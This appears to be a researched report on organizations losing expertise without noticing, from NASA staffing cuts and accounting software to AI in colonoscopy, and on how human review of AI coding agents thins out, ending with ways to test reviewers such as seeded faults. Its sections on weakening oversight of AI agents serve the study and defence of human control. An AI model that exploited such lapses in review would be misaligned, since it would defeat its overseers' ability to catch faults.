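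Both agencies have also lost many staff. The Energy Department's workforce shrank by more than 3,500 in 2025, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General (2025). NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants that year, nearly 22 percent, after the administration ordered government-wide cuts. GAO's *NASA* (2026) reports that 25 of NASA's 36 major projects have been affected. The program building the rocket for NASA's moon missions lost 20 percent of its civil servants, according to NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA’s Plan to Land on the Moon*. In February 2026 NASA's administrator announced plans to resume hiring and fill skill gaps, but the president's proposed 2027 budget would cut the agency's funding by more than 20 percent.

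NASA's project figures for the same period look fairly good, but it is too early to judge the staff cuts by them because spacecraft take years to build. Of 18 major projects in development, two reported new delays totaling two months, and three reported cost overruns totaling $501 million. More than half of the overruns came from the Orion crew capsule.

After 36 years, no administration can claim it didn't know about the weaknesses in general terms, so they look mostly like an accepted risk. But being on the list is a poor measure of expertise, since NASA was on it throughout the years when Decarolis and colleagues found the agency to be among the most competent federal buyers.

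Recent decisions to reduce oversight are harder to classify. In March 2025 the energy secretary ordered changes to the rules for approving large projects, to cut what he considered unnecessary administrative burdens on the national laboratories. That counts as an accepted risk only if he knew which problems the approvals had been catching. NASA's plan to fill skill gaps within a year of the cuts suggests that the government had not worked out beforehand which skills it could spare, although political pressure could also explain the change.

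### Hidden from the people who decide

Flight safety inspectors, engineers and auditors saw that experience was declining and told their superiors in writing, so a loss of expertise is not invisible to everyone. A narrower claim is that the loss tends to be hidden from the people who decide on staff and money. This fits the Nimrod warning well. It fits NASA only until 1999, when the agency's leaders recognized the shortage but seem to have underestimated it.

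People may notice the loss less often than the record suggests, because a loss nobody notices leaves no warning in the files. Investigators also usually search the files only after a disaster. The Columbia Board reviewed more than 50 earlier reports on NASA and the shuttle, but an agency that has had no disaster is unlikely to get such a review.

The warnings also mostly described staffing, experience, workload and morale, so an agency head could read them without learning how many faults his engineers missed.

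## How people who rely on automated tools lose skill without noticing

The inspectors and engineers who warned about the Nimrod and the shuttle still knew enough to see that something was wrong. If a tool takes over a task for everyone who does it, soon nobody may know enough to see that. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a tool or another party takes over the task. Showing that it happens unnoticed requires evidence that people get worse at a task when they rely on a tool, and separate evidence that they don't realize it. Most studies provide only one of these.

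### An accounting firm switches off its software

In 2015, a Finnish firm with nearly 1,000 employees stopped using a conventional, non-AI program that its accountants had relied on for years, and found that the accountants could no longer do the work without it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and analyzed it further in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

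The firm kept accounts for other companies, including records of fixed assets such as buildings and machinery. A company spreads the cost of a machine over several years as depreciation, but the amount in its accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax. Someone has to track the difference so that the two sets of figures don't diverge. The accountants entered an asset's price and depreciation method, and the program did the rest, producing a report that looked just like the tax office's form.

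With the program, mistakes that used to bring questions from the tax office almost disappeared. When the office did ask about an unusual item, the program's report often contained the answer, and one accountant recalled copying it into her reply. The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. Another accountant remembered not paying attention during training on new tax rules because the vendor would build them into the software.

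Managers dropped the program because they wanted a single accounting system for the whole firm, and they did not realize how much the program did. The accountants did not know either, so they could not tell the managers everything the new system would need. The firm decided to leave out what someone had called a "luxury feature", which was actually the function that allocated the depreciation differences. Nobody made the allocations by hand, because the accountants did not know that anyone had to.

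Clients and the tax agency later asked why the balance sheets did not match, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to bring in consultants from the old program's vendor to trace the errors and correct the tax reports.

### Reliance and complacency

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the accountants' loss of skill as a loop. Fixed-asset accounting is tedious, so the accountants hand it to software. The software rarely fails, so they stop following its steps, checking its results and keeping up with tax law. As their skill fades, the work becomes harder to do by hand, which gives them another reason to rely on the software.

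Managers can get caught in a similar loop. The software makes the firm more efficient, so they see little reason to spend time maintaining skills. At this firm, one employee was responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date, and that person left soon after the firm dropped the software. Managers had encouraged the other accountants to attend outside training but did not require it, and nobody assessed their skills.

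Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conclude that workers and managers may both fail to acknowledge the loss of skill while the software keeps running. One accountant told them there had been no danger, because the program worked. Her team leader said the firm had not recognized that skills could erode.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The researchers conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves. All the interviews took place after the firm had dropped the program, and accountants who missed it had a reason to stress how hard their work had become. The missing allocations are firmer evidence than anyone's memories, but the accountants may have either forgotten the skill or never learned it. One accountant in the 2018 paper had not done this work before the program arrived. The firm used the program for more than a decade according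 to the earlier paper, but for seven years according to the later one.

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Few people need to know how to change gears by hand if they only drive automatic cars. But the accountants remained legally responsible for tax reports they could no longer check.

A good tool can hide a large loss of skill. Suppose the bridge agency buys software that finds 70 of the 100 faults in a year's designs, and an engineer who finds 60 percent of faults on her own reviews the designs afterwards. She finds 18 of the remaining 30, for a total of 88. Years later her detection rate has fallen to 20 percent, so she finds only 6 of the 30, for a total of 76. Her detection rate has fallen by two-thirds, but the total has fallen by only 14 percent. Because 76 is still well above the 60 she used to find alone, her manager could reasonably conclude that she is better at her job than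 before the agency bought the software.

An *unaided test*, which measures what people can do without the tool or contractor, would show the loss. The accounting firm gave its staff such a test by accident.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for deskilling because clinics already measure doctors' performance. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 685 patients in which such a tool raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

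Four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and switched it on for some dates and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at these clinics, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the roughly three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of examinations without AI (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

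The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational and compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the drop. For example, patients in the later period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

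Critics had other explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. Allan Tucker, another AI professor, pointed out that the endoscopy department went through major changes midway through the study.

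The missed growths may also have been mostly the less dangerous ones, since the number of advanced adenomas found per examination was almost the same in both periods.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), offered a more favorable reading. If a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may focus less on spotting them and more on examining the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do next. The letter calls this "skill reallocation" and considers it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. The Polish figures cannot confirm this explanation because they don't measure where the doctors directed their attention.

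Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions. They also argued that deskilling could make AI look better than it is. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28 percent of patients before an AI tool arrives, and afterwards find them in 28 percent with the tool and 22 percent without it. A trial comparing examinations with and without the tool would then show an improvement of six percentage points, even though doctors using the tool find adenomas no more often than they did before it arrived.

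### Norwegian doctors after the AI was gone

A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

| Examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
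|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from their results before it was introduced. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better, and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. If the drop in the Polish study was real, it may have come from a habit of waiting for the tool's markings, which disappears once doctors stop using the tool. Such a habit would matter more to a clinic where the tool sometimes breaks down than to one that gives it up for good.

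The Norwegian study does not rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The study also counted only polyps of at least 5 millimeters, so it would have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

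Pedersen and colleagues describe similar results from a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after an AI tool was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. But doctors may improve with practice over three years whatever tools they use, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI. Sánchez classifies the evidence for deskilling among doctors as a "signal", a label for claims that rest on a single study or on designs open to other explanations.

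Research on office software is also divided. The 2018 accounting paper cites one study in which companies' planning software did not make staff less skilled. In another study it cites, workers came to know less about the task but more about the system that did it. They could do their jobs well as long as they had the system.

### People who learn a task with AI

The doctors had learned their skill long before they used AI, but a beginner who relies on AI from the start may never learn it.

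Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested this on 52 software engineers. All of them had to write code with a programming library new to them, and half had an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. They did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

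How the engineers used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who had it write most of the code tended to score poorly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain ideas did about as well as people who worked without it. Shen and Tamkin did not assign engineers to these approaches, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The quiz also came right after one short task and measured what people had learned rather than what skill they had lost.

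A field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues is better evidence that a tool's design matters, because it compared two kinds of AI help among nearly a thousand high school students practicing math in Turkey. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48 percent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. Other students used a version of GPT-4 that made them work through the reasoning instead of just giving them answers. They did 127 percent better in practice and largely avoided the lower exam scores.

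In both experiments, people who had used AI did worse on a test without it than people who had never had it. This doesn't show that the AI users lost a skill, since neither group may have had much to begin with. But the effect may be much the same for an organization that has to replace retiring experts. If a bridge agency's recruits learn to review designs with AI, they might never learn to find a bad soil value themselves.

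Unaided performance can also fall quickly. In randomized experiments published in April 2026, 1,222 participants worked on problems such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People who had AI help did better while they had it. After it was taken away, they did worse than people who had worked alone throughout, and they were more likely to give up. About ten minutes of help was enough to cause this. People can hardly forget arithmetic in ten minutes, so the drop probably had more to do with effort and persistence than with lost skill. The same may be true of the Polish doctors.

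### People who overestimate their work with AI

None of this shows whether people notice how well they are doing. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues tested that in two studies, with 246 and 452 participants, using logical reasoning problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In the first study, participants solved 20 problems with ChatGPT's help and then estimated their scores. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* reports that they scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population that had not used AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

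People often overestimate their scores without AI too, so AI may not have caused all of the error. It is more unusual that weak and strong performers misjudged themselves by similar amounts, unlike the students in Kruger and Dunning's experiments. Even people who are good at logic seem to have trouble telling how many of the answers are right when they use AI.

The participants judged how well they had done with AI, and nobody asked them how they would do without it. The experiment therefore shows that people can misjudge work they produce with a tool, but not that they overlook a decline in their own ability. LSAT problems also come with no feedback, while an accountant who files a wrong tax report may eventually hear from the tax office.

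Other experiments suggest why people might misjudge such work. In a study of 301 people by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations from an AI made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another, by Jingshu Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their own judgment moved toward the confidence the AI expressed, and it stayed there after the AI was gone. An engineer who reviews designs with an AI that sounds confident might therefore keep trusting her own judgment when the software is down.

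People can also rely too little on AI. In a study of 249 people by Gaole He and colleagues, those who overestimated their own competence tended to ignore good advice from an AI. Explanations can help too, if they show people where their reasoning differs from the AI's.

### Developers who felt faster

A trial by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, is often cited as evidence that people misjudge AI's effects on them. In 2025, 16 experienced developers of open-source software worked on 246 tasks in projects they already knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most of them used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

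The developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when AI was allowed. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20 percent.

The developers made this error even though they had done the work themselves and could have timed it. METR measured how long tasks took, not how well the developers could program without AI, so their skill may not have declined. But the trial shows that experienced people can misjudge how a tool affects their work, which makes it more plausible that they could also misjudge how it affects their skill.

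The slowdown finding may be out of date. In February 2026, METR reported on a second round with newer tools. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now appeared to finish tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 percent faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and some had refused to take part.

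The new estimates mean that a developer who feels faster today may well be right, though they do not undo the earlier finding that developers had misjudged their speed. People's refusal to work without a tool also makes deskilling hard to study, because nobody can measure how well those people would work without it.

### Measuring skill and self-assessment together

The most direct way to find out whether people lose skill without noticing would be to test experienced workers without their tools repeatedly over several years, while also asking them how good they think they are. None of these studies did that. The accounting case covers enough time, but the researchers arrived only after the loss was discovered. The Polish study measured the doctors' performance twice, but it did not measure whether they noticed any change.

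Bastani and colleagues' school experiment probably comes closest to showing how people lose skill without noticing. In a survey, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, although they did worse on an exam taken without AI. Students who had used the tutoring version thought they had done better on the exam than they had. But the experiment lasted only a few months, and it involved teenagers learning math rather than professionals losing a skill they had once mastered.

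Many professionals seem to know about the general danger. In a US survey described by Scientific American, 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. But a doctor who shares that worry may still not know when she has missed an adenoma.

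## How human supervision of AI agents could lapse unseen

A doctor who uses an AI tool during a colonoscopy still does the examination herself. But an *AI agent* is software that can carry out a long task, such as writing and testing a program, with little help. The person in charge may only give instructions and approve the result, much as a buyer does with a contractor.

Suppose the bridge agency has an AI agent design its new bridges, and one of its engineers reads and approves each design. She no longer designs anything, and neither do the recruits who will eventually replace her. If her judgment fades, she can keep approving designs, and the agency's records will look the same as before. Some steps in this argument have much better support than others.

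| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| AI does the work and a person approves it | Company figures from 2025 and 2026 |
| The person examines less of the work | Records of code review, with some contrary findings |
| The person becomes less able to judge the work | Mixed experiments on deskilling, and analogy with buyers |
| Nobody notices | Mostly analogy with buyers |

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

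The argument is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer had taken over routine control. A human operator had to watch the computer and step in if something went wrong.

Bainbridge argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Skills fade without use, so somebody who once ran a plant by hand becomes inexperienced after years of watching it run. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual happens, which demands more skill than normal running. Their understanding of the plant also depends on using it and seeing the results, which Bainbridge doubted classroom teaching could replace. She reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

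Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can signal a problem, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also compensate for a fault, hiding it until it is beyond control.

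Companies often install a computer because it makes better decisions than people do. If they then ask a person to judge those decisions, Bainbridge wrote, they give that person "an impossible task".

Her paper is an argument supported by a few experiments, and not all of it applies to supervising AI agents. A control-room operator may have only seconds to act, while a code reviewer can take a break and reread a page. Her points about practice apply more widely because they don't depend on speed.

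### Warnings from people who work with AI

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of its AI model, Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. Its report describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. One employee worried less about losing the ability to work without AI than about losing the ability to use it safely. A security engineer recalled a clever proposal from Claude that was dangerous in a way only an experienced person would recognize.

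In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, more than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Some respondents saw the danger, but Anthropic did not test whether their skills had declined. The respondents may also have been unusually interested in the subject, and they did not answer anonymously.

Some later accounts describe less checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying he barely looked at raw code anymore. An employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

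The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, published in July 2026, argues that better AI can weaken oversight, because people get less practice as AI takes on more of the work. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them might no longer notice an important omission. It claims that many overseers could no longer do the job without AI, but it is an opinion piece and doesn't cite a number. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) places more responsibility on the companies that develop agents, arguing that they leave almost all oversight to users and design agents in ways that make it harder.

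### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Suppose an engineer wrote and merged 100 lines of code a day in 2024. She now merges 800 a day, and Claude writes at least 640 of them. To check all of Claude's code, she would have to read more than six times as many lines each day as she used to write.

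These figures do not show that engineers have stopped practicing. If Claude writes at least 80 percent of the code, the engineer who wrote 100 lines in 2024 could now be writing as many as 160 herself. But she could also be writing fewer, and one Anthropic employee reported having written no code for about five months. Anthropic also cautions that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity.

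Anthropic says its engineers direct and review Claude's work, and expects human review to become a bottleneck if people can't keep up. By August, Claude was "leading" 26 percent of the company's research and development, meaning it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do this without understanding the work.

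### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on what happened to review at another company, an unnamed software firm. The paper analyzes 196,212 *pull requests* by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests that each engineer merged per month.

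The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90 percent of all pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that drew a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated AI review rose from about 19 percent of pull requests to 84 percent.

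Applying these shares to 100 pull requests before the change and 310 afterwards gives a rough idea of the scale.

| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number without any human review grew ninefold.

The usual signs of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues reason that if weaker review had let many more faults through, reverts and follow-up fixes should have increased. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out some harm to it, because these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems.

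The revert rate could stay steady even as quality declines, because developers revert a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault. Suppose 4 percent of merged changes are faulty and developers soon discover half of the faults, so they revert 2 percent of changes. If weaker review then doubles the faulty share to 8 percent, but developers discover only a quarter of the faults because they read less of the code, they still revert 2 percent.

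These percentages are invented, and this explanation is an inference that the study did not test. Automated review may instead have kept quality steady. But He and colleagues suggest that quality problems could build up unnoticed when people review less of the code.

There were also signs of careful review. After the company set its goal, AI-written pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments than comparable ones by the same developer and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging. The company may therefore have had some reviewers who looked closely at AI-written code and many changes that nobody reviewed.

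### More code, fewer comments per line

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source projects from 224 organizations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code the median regular contributor submitted rose by 183 percent. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of the earlier rate for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for the others. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, for almost three times as much code.

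The share of pull requests that people reviewed changed less. It stayed at around 80 percent for pull requests without signs of AI use and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. This gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the results by contributor. Accounts that used automation to submit large numbers of pull requests got much less human review.

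Other research on open-source projects is divided. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those written by people.

The number of comments is as ambiguous as the bridge agency's fault count. Researchers could resolve the ambiguity by measuring the share of faults that reviewers catch in AI-written code, but none of these studies did so.

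Security research provides more evidence on how many faults the code contains. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study in which 45 percent of AI-written code samples failed security tests. It also cites work reporting that developers trust AI-written code too much, skip careful review, and rate it as more secure than human-written code. These findings suggest that developers miss faults, but don't show what share they miss.

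### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, and to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust automated systems too much. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

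These duties do not apply yet. The EU planned to apply most of them from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Software development in general is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties will not cover most review of AI-written code.

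Bodkin and colleagues note that even where the Act's oversight requirements apply, it does not specify clearly how much an overseer must understand. A company could keep a training certificate for an overseer who last did the work herself years ago, and an inspector who checked only the certificate would not be testing what she understands now. According to the World Economic Forum article, a law can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that she can tell when she should. EU data protection law already restricts decisions that machines make alone, and regulators interpret it as requiring a reviewer with enough authority and knowledge to overrule the machine.

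Supervision may also be impractical when agents work very quickly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency switches may be ineffective and that people may be unable to undo an agent's actions. Oversight can be expensive enough to remove much of the benefit of letting an agent work on its own. A company that wants to save money therefore has a reason to keep the required reviewer but give her little time to review.

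### Whether supervisors still need the old skills

One reply is that people will replace their old skills with new ones. Several Anthropic employees compared AI with earlier changes in programming. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, but modern languages handle it for them, and few people regret the change. But one engineer pointed out that most programmers had lost a deep understanding of memory as a result.

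According to *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous review of research on AI and thinking, the philosopher Andy Clark makes a broader version of this argument. He argues that people have always used tools to think, and notes that human Go players explored new strategies after AI programs transformed the game.

These cases are encouraging, but they differ from supervising an agent. A programming language follows fixed rules, so programmers can usually rely on it without checking its output each time. An agent has to interpret a request and may misunderstand it. Go players also still play their own games, so they stay in practice.

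Another Anthropic employee admitted to losing programming skills but said the skills could come back if needed. That may be true of people who learned to program before AI, but newcomers would have nothing to recover. The Decoder's *Returns on intuition* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying the company is hiring more people with a lot of experience because their intuition has become more valuable. This helps the company supervise AI now, but those people first learned as beginners, and if most companies hired this way, fewer beginners would get the chance to learn.

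Automated checks might make human expertise less necessary. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The company's existing checks had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third would be a real improvement. But the estimate doesn't show how many faults Claude would miss that people catch.

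*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, reports that AI-written tests can run successfully yet detect faults less well than human-written ones. It also reports that the project behind curl, a widely used program, fixed more than a hundred problems found by AI tools, but its leader, Daniel Stenberg, said people still had to decide which findings mattered. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, much as an agency's engineers may share a contractor's blind spots if they learned their methods from that contractor.

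A third possibility is that supervisors need different knowledge from the people or machines doing the work. Kelman made this argument about government buyers, and it applies well where an agent's results are easy to check. Anthropic's staff said they preferred to give Claude easy-to-check tasks. Reviewing code may also keep some skills in practice, if people actually read it. But if a program has to handle rare events correctly, somebody must know enough to ask what happens when one occurs.

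### How an AI agent differs from a contractor

When a public agency hires a contractor to design a bridge, at least one of the contractor's engineers should understand the design. If an AI agent designs the bridge and the agency's engineer approves the design without understanding it, perhaps nobody understands it. An agency that distrusts a contractor can ask another firm to question the designers. It can also question an AI agent, but someone then has to judge the agent's answers as well.

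In other ways, an agent is easier to check. The agency can have it repeat a task many times or compare its work with another agent's, at much lower cost than hiring several contractors. If the agent writes software, people who use that software may also find some of the faults in it within hours.

So far, the records from software companies mainly show people reading less of the code, not losing the ability to judge it. Their situation is more like that of the Nimrod team, which did not read its reports carefully, than that of an agency whose experts have all left. A company whose developers can still judge code can give them more time to do so. But coding agents came into wide use only in 2025, and most of the people now supervising them learned to program without them.

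## How an organization can test its own ability to oversee

The software firm that doubled its output could deliberately put a few faults into AI-written code and count how many its developers miss. The bridge agency's managers could do the same with the contractor's designs. Neither organization would have to rely on a falling fault count or on its reviewers' own opinion of how well they catch faults.

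To test whether its reviewers catch faults, an organization needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on their judgment. Reviewers can't list the faults they overlook, and managers who have never designed a bridge can't grade reviews of bridge designs. Either someone must know the answer in advance, or an outside examiner must supply it.

| Method | Where the right answer comes from | What it can miss |
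|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults | The person who planted them | Kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant |
| Two independent reviewers | A comparison of their lists | Faults that neither reviewer can recognize |
| Covert or blind test | A tester who hides the test among ordinary work | Weaknesses the tester did not try to exploit |
| Demonstration before a regulator | The regulator's specialists | Gaps that the specialists share |
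| Unaided test | A solved problem or an outside examiner | Skills that the exercise does not need |

### Planting faults

A *seeded fault* is a known fault that somebody plants in work under review to measure what share of faults the reviewers catch. Suppose an outside engineer adds 20 faults to a year's bridge designs, keeps a sealed list of them, and lets the agency's reviewers work as usual. The reviewers report 35 faults. Five are on the list, so the reviewers caught a quarter of the planted faults. The other 30 are the contractor's own mistakes. If the reviewers find real faults at the same rate, those 30 are a quarter of all the mistakes the contractor made.

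real faults present = real faults found ÷ detection rate = 30 ÷ 0.25 = 120

About 90 real faults have therefore escaped.

With only 20 planted faults, luck has a large effect on the estimate. A 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 9 to 49 percent, so the designs could contain from about 60 to 350 real faults. Planting 100 faults and finding 25 would narrow the range to roughly 90 to 180. But even the small test can reveal a large loss of skill. Reviewers who could still find 60 percent of faults would find five or fewer out of 20 only about once in 600 tests.

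The calculation assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. If the outside engineer plants obvious mistakes and the reviewers find half of them, the formula gives 60 real faults instead of 120. An agency that has lost its experts may not be able to invent subtler ones, but it could reuse mistakes from its archive, such as faults that its stronger reviewers once caught or that builders discovered on site. The agency already knows what these faults are, even if nobody on its current staff could have found them.

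The test should also include some designs known to be sound, because a reviewer who objected to every page would find all the planted faults but would be no use to the agency. Somebody also has to remove the planted faults before construction starts, including the ones the reviewers missed.

### Comparing two reviewers

The agency does not need to plant faults if it gives the same designs to two reviewers who work separately. Suppose Ana finds 30 faults, Ben finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. Ana has found 12 of the 20 faults on Ben's list, or 60 percent. If they work independently, Ben's list is a fair sample of all the faults, so Ana has probably found about 60 percent of the total.

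total faults = 30 ÷ (12 ÷ 20) = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

Together they have found 38 different faults (30 + 20 − 12), which leaves about 12 that neither noticed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They tag some fish, release them, and later see what share of a new catch has tags.

The estimate is too low if Ana and Ben tend to notice the same faults. Suppose the designs contain 100 faults, of which Ana finds 30 and Ben finds 20. If their findings were independent, Ana would find about 30 percent of Ben's 20 faults, or 6, and the formula would correctly give 100 (30 × 20 ÷ 6). But if both learned their methods from the same contractor, they might have 12 faults in common, and the estimate would fall to 50. The estimate also leaves out faults that neither can recognize, such as errors in a kind of flood calculation they never learned, because these appear on neither list.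 The estimate is too high if Ana checks mainly foundations and Ben mainly steelwork, because their lists will overlap very little.

Agreement between experts is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a 2024 case in Rhode Island in which three crime laboratory examiners declared a match between items that must have come from different types of gun. It also warns that a second examiner who knows the first one's conclusion tends to reinforce mistakes instead of catching them. At the bridge agency, Ben should not see Ana's comments until he has handed in his own.

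Someone also has to decide whether each item on the lists is really a fault. If Ana reports ten harmless oddities as faults, they will inflate the estimate. An agency with nobody who can judge this would need an outside engineer.

### Guns and bombs at the airport

Airport security uses both planted threats and covert tests on a large scale. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for screening at about 440 US airports, uses software that projects pictures of guns and explosives onto X-ray images of real bags, and screeners have to spot them. *Covert Testing*, the TSA's own description of the program, put the number of pictures in the tens of thousands.

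 A screener whose monthly score falls below a target has to take remedial training.

GAO's 2016 report *Aviation Security* found gaps in this program. In 2013, nearly 14 percent of airports sent headquarters no results. TSA officials said this was partly because the software did not work with some new X-ray machines, so the images had stayed off for long periods. By buying better machines, the TSA had temporarily lost a way to test the screeners who used them. In 2017, as GAO later recorded, the TSA concluded that the images kept screeners alert but were of little use for designing training.

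Planted images test only whether a screener recognizes a threat on a screen. In a covert test, somebody tries to carry a weapon or fake bomb through the checkpoint, which also tests the scanners, bag searches and pat-downs. Local TSA staff ran many of these tests. In 2015 the agency hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse than in the local tests. TSA officials suspected that screeners had often known when a local test was under way. Staff at one small airport said they had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognize.

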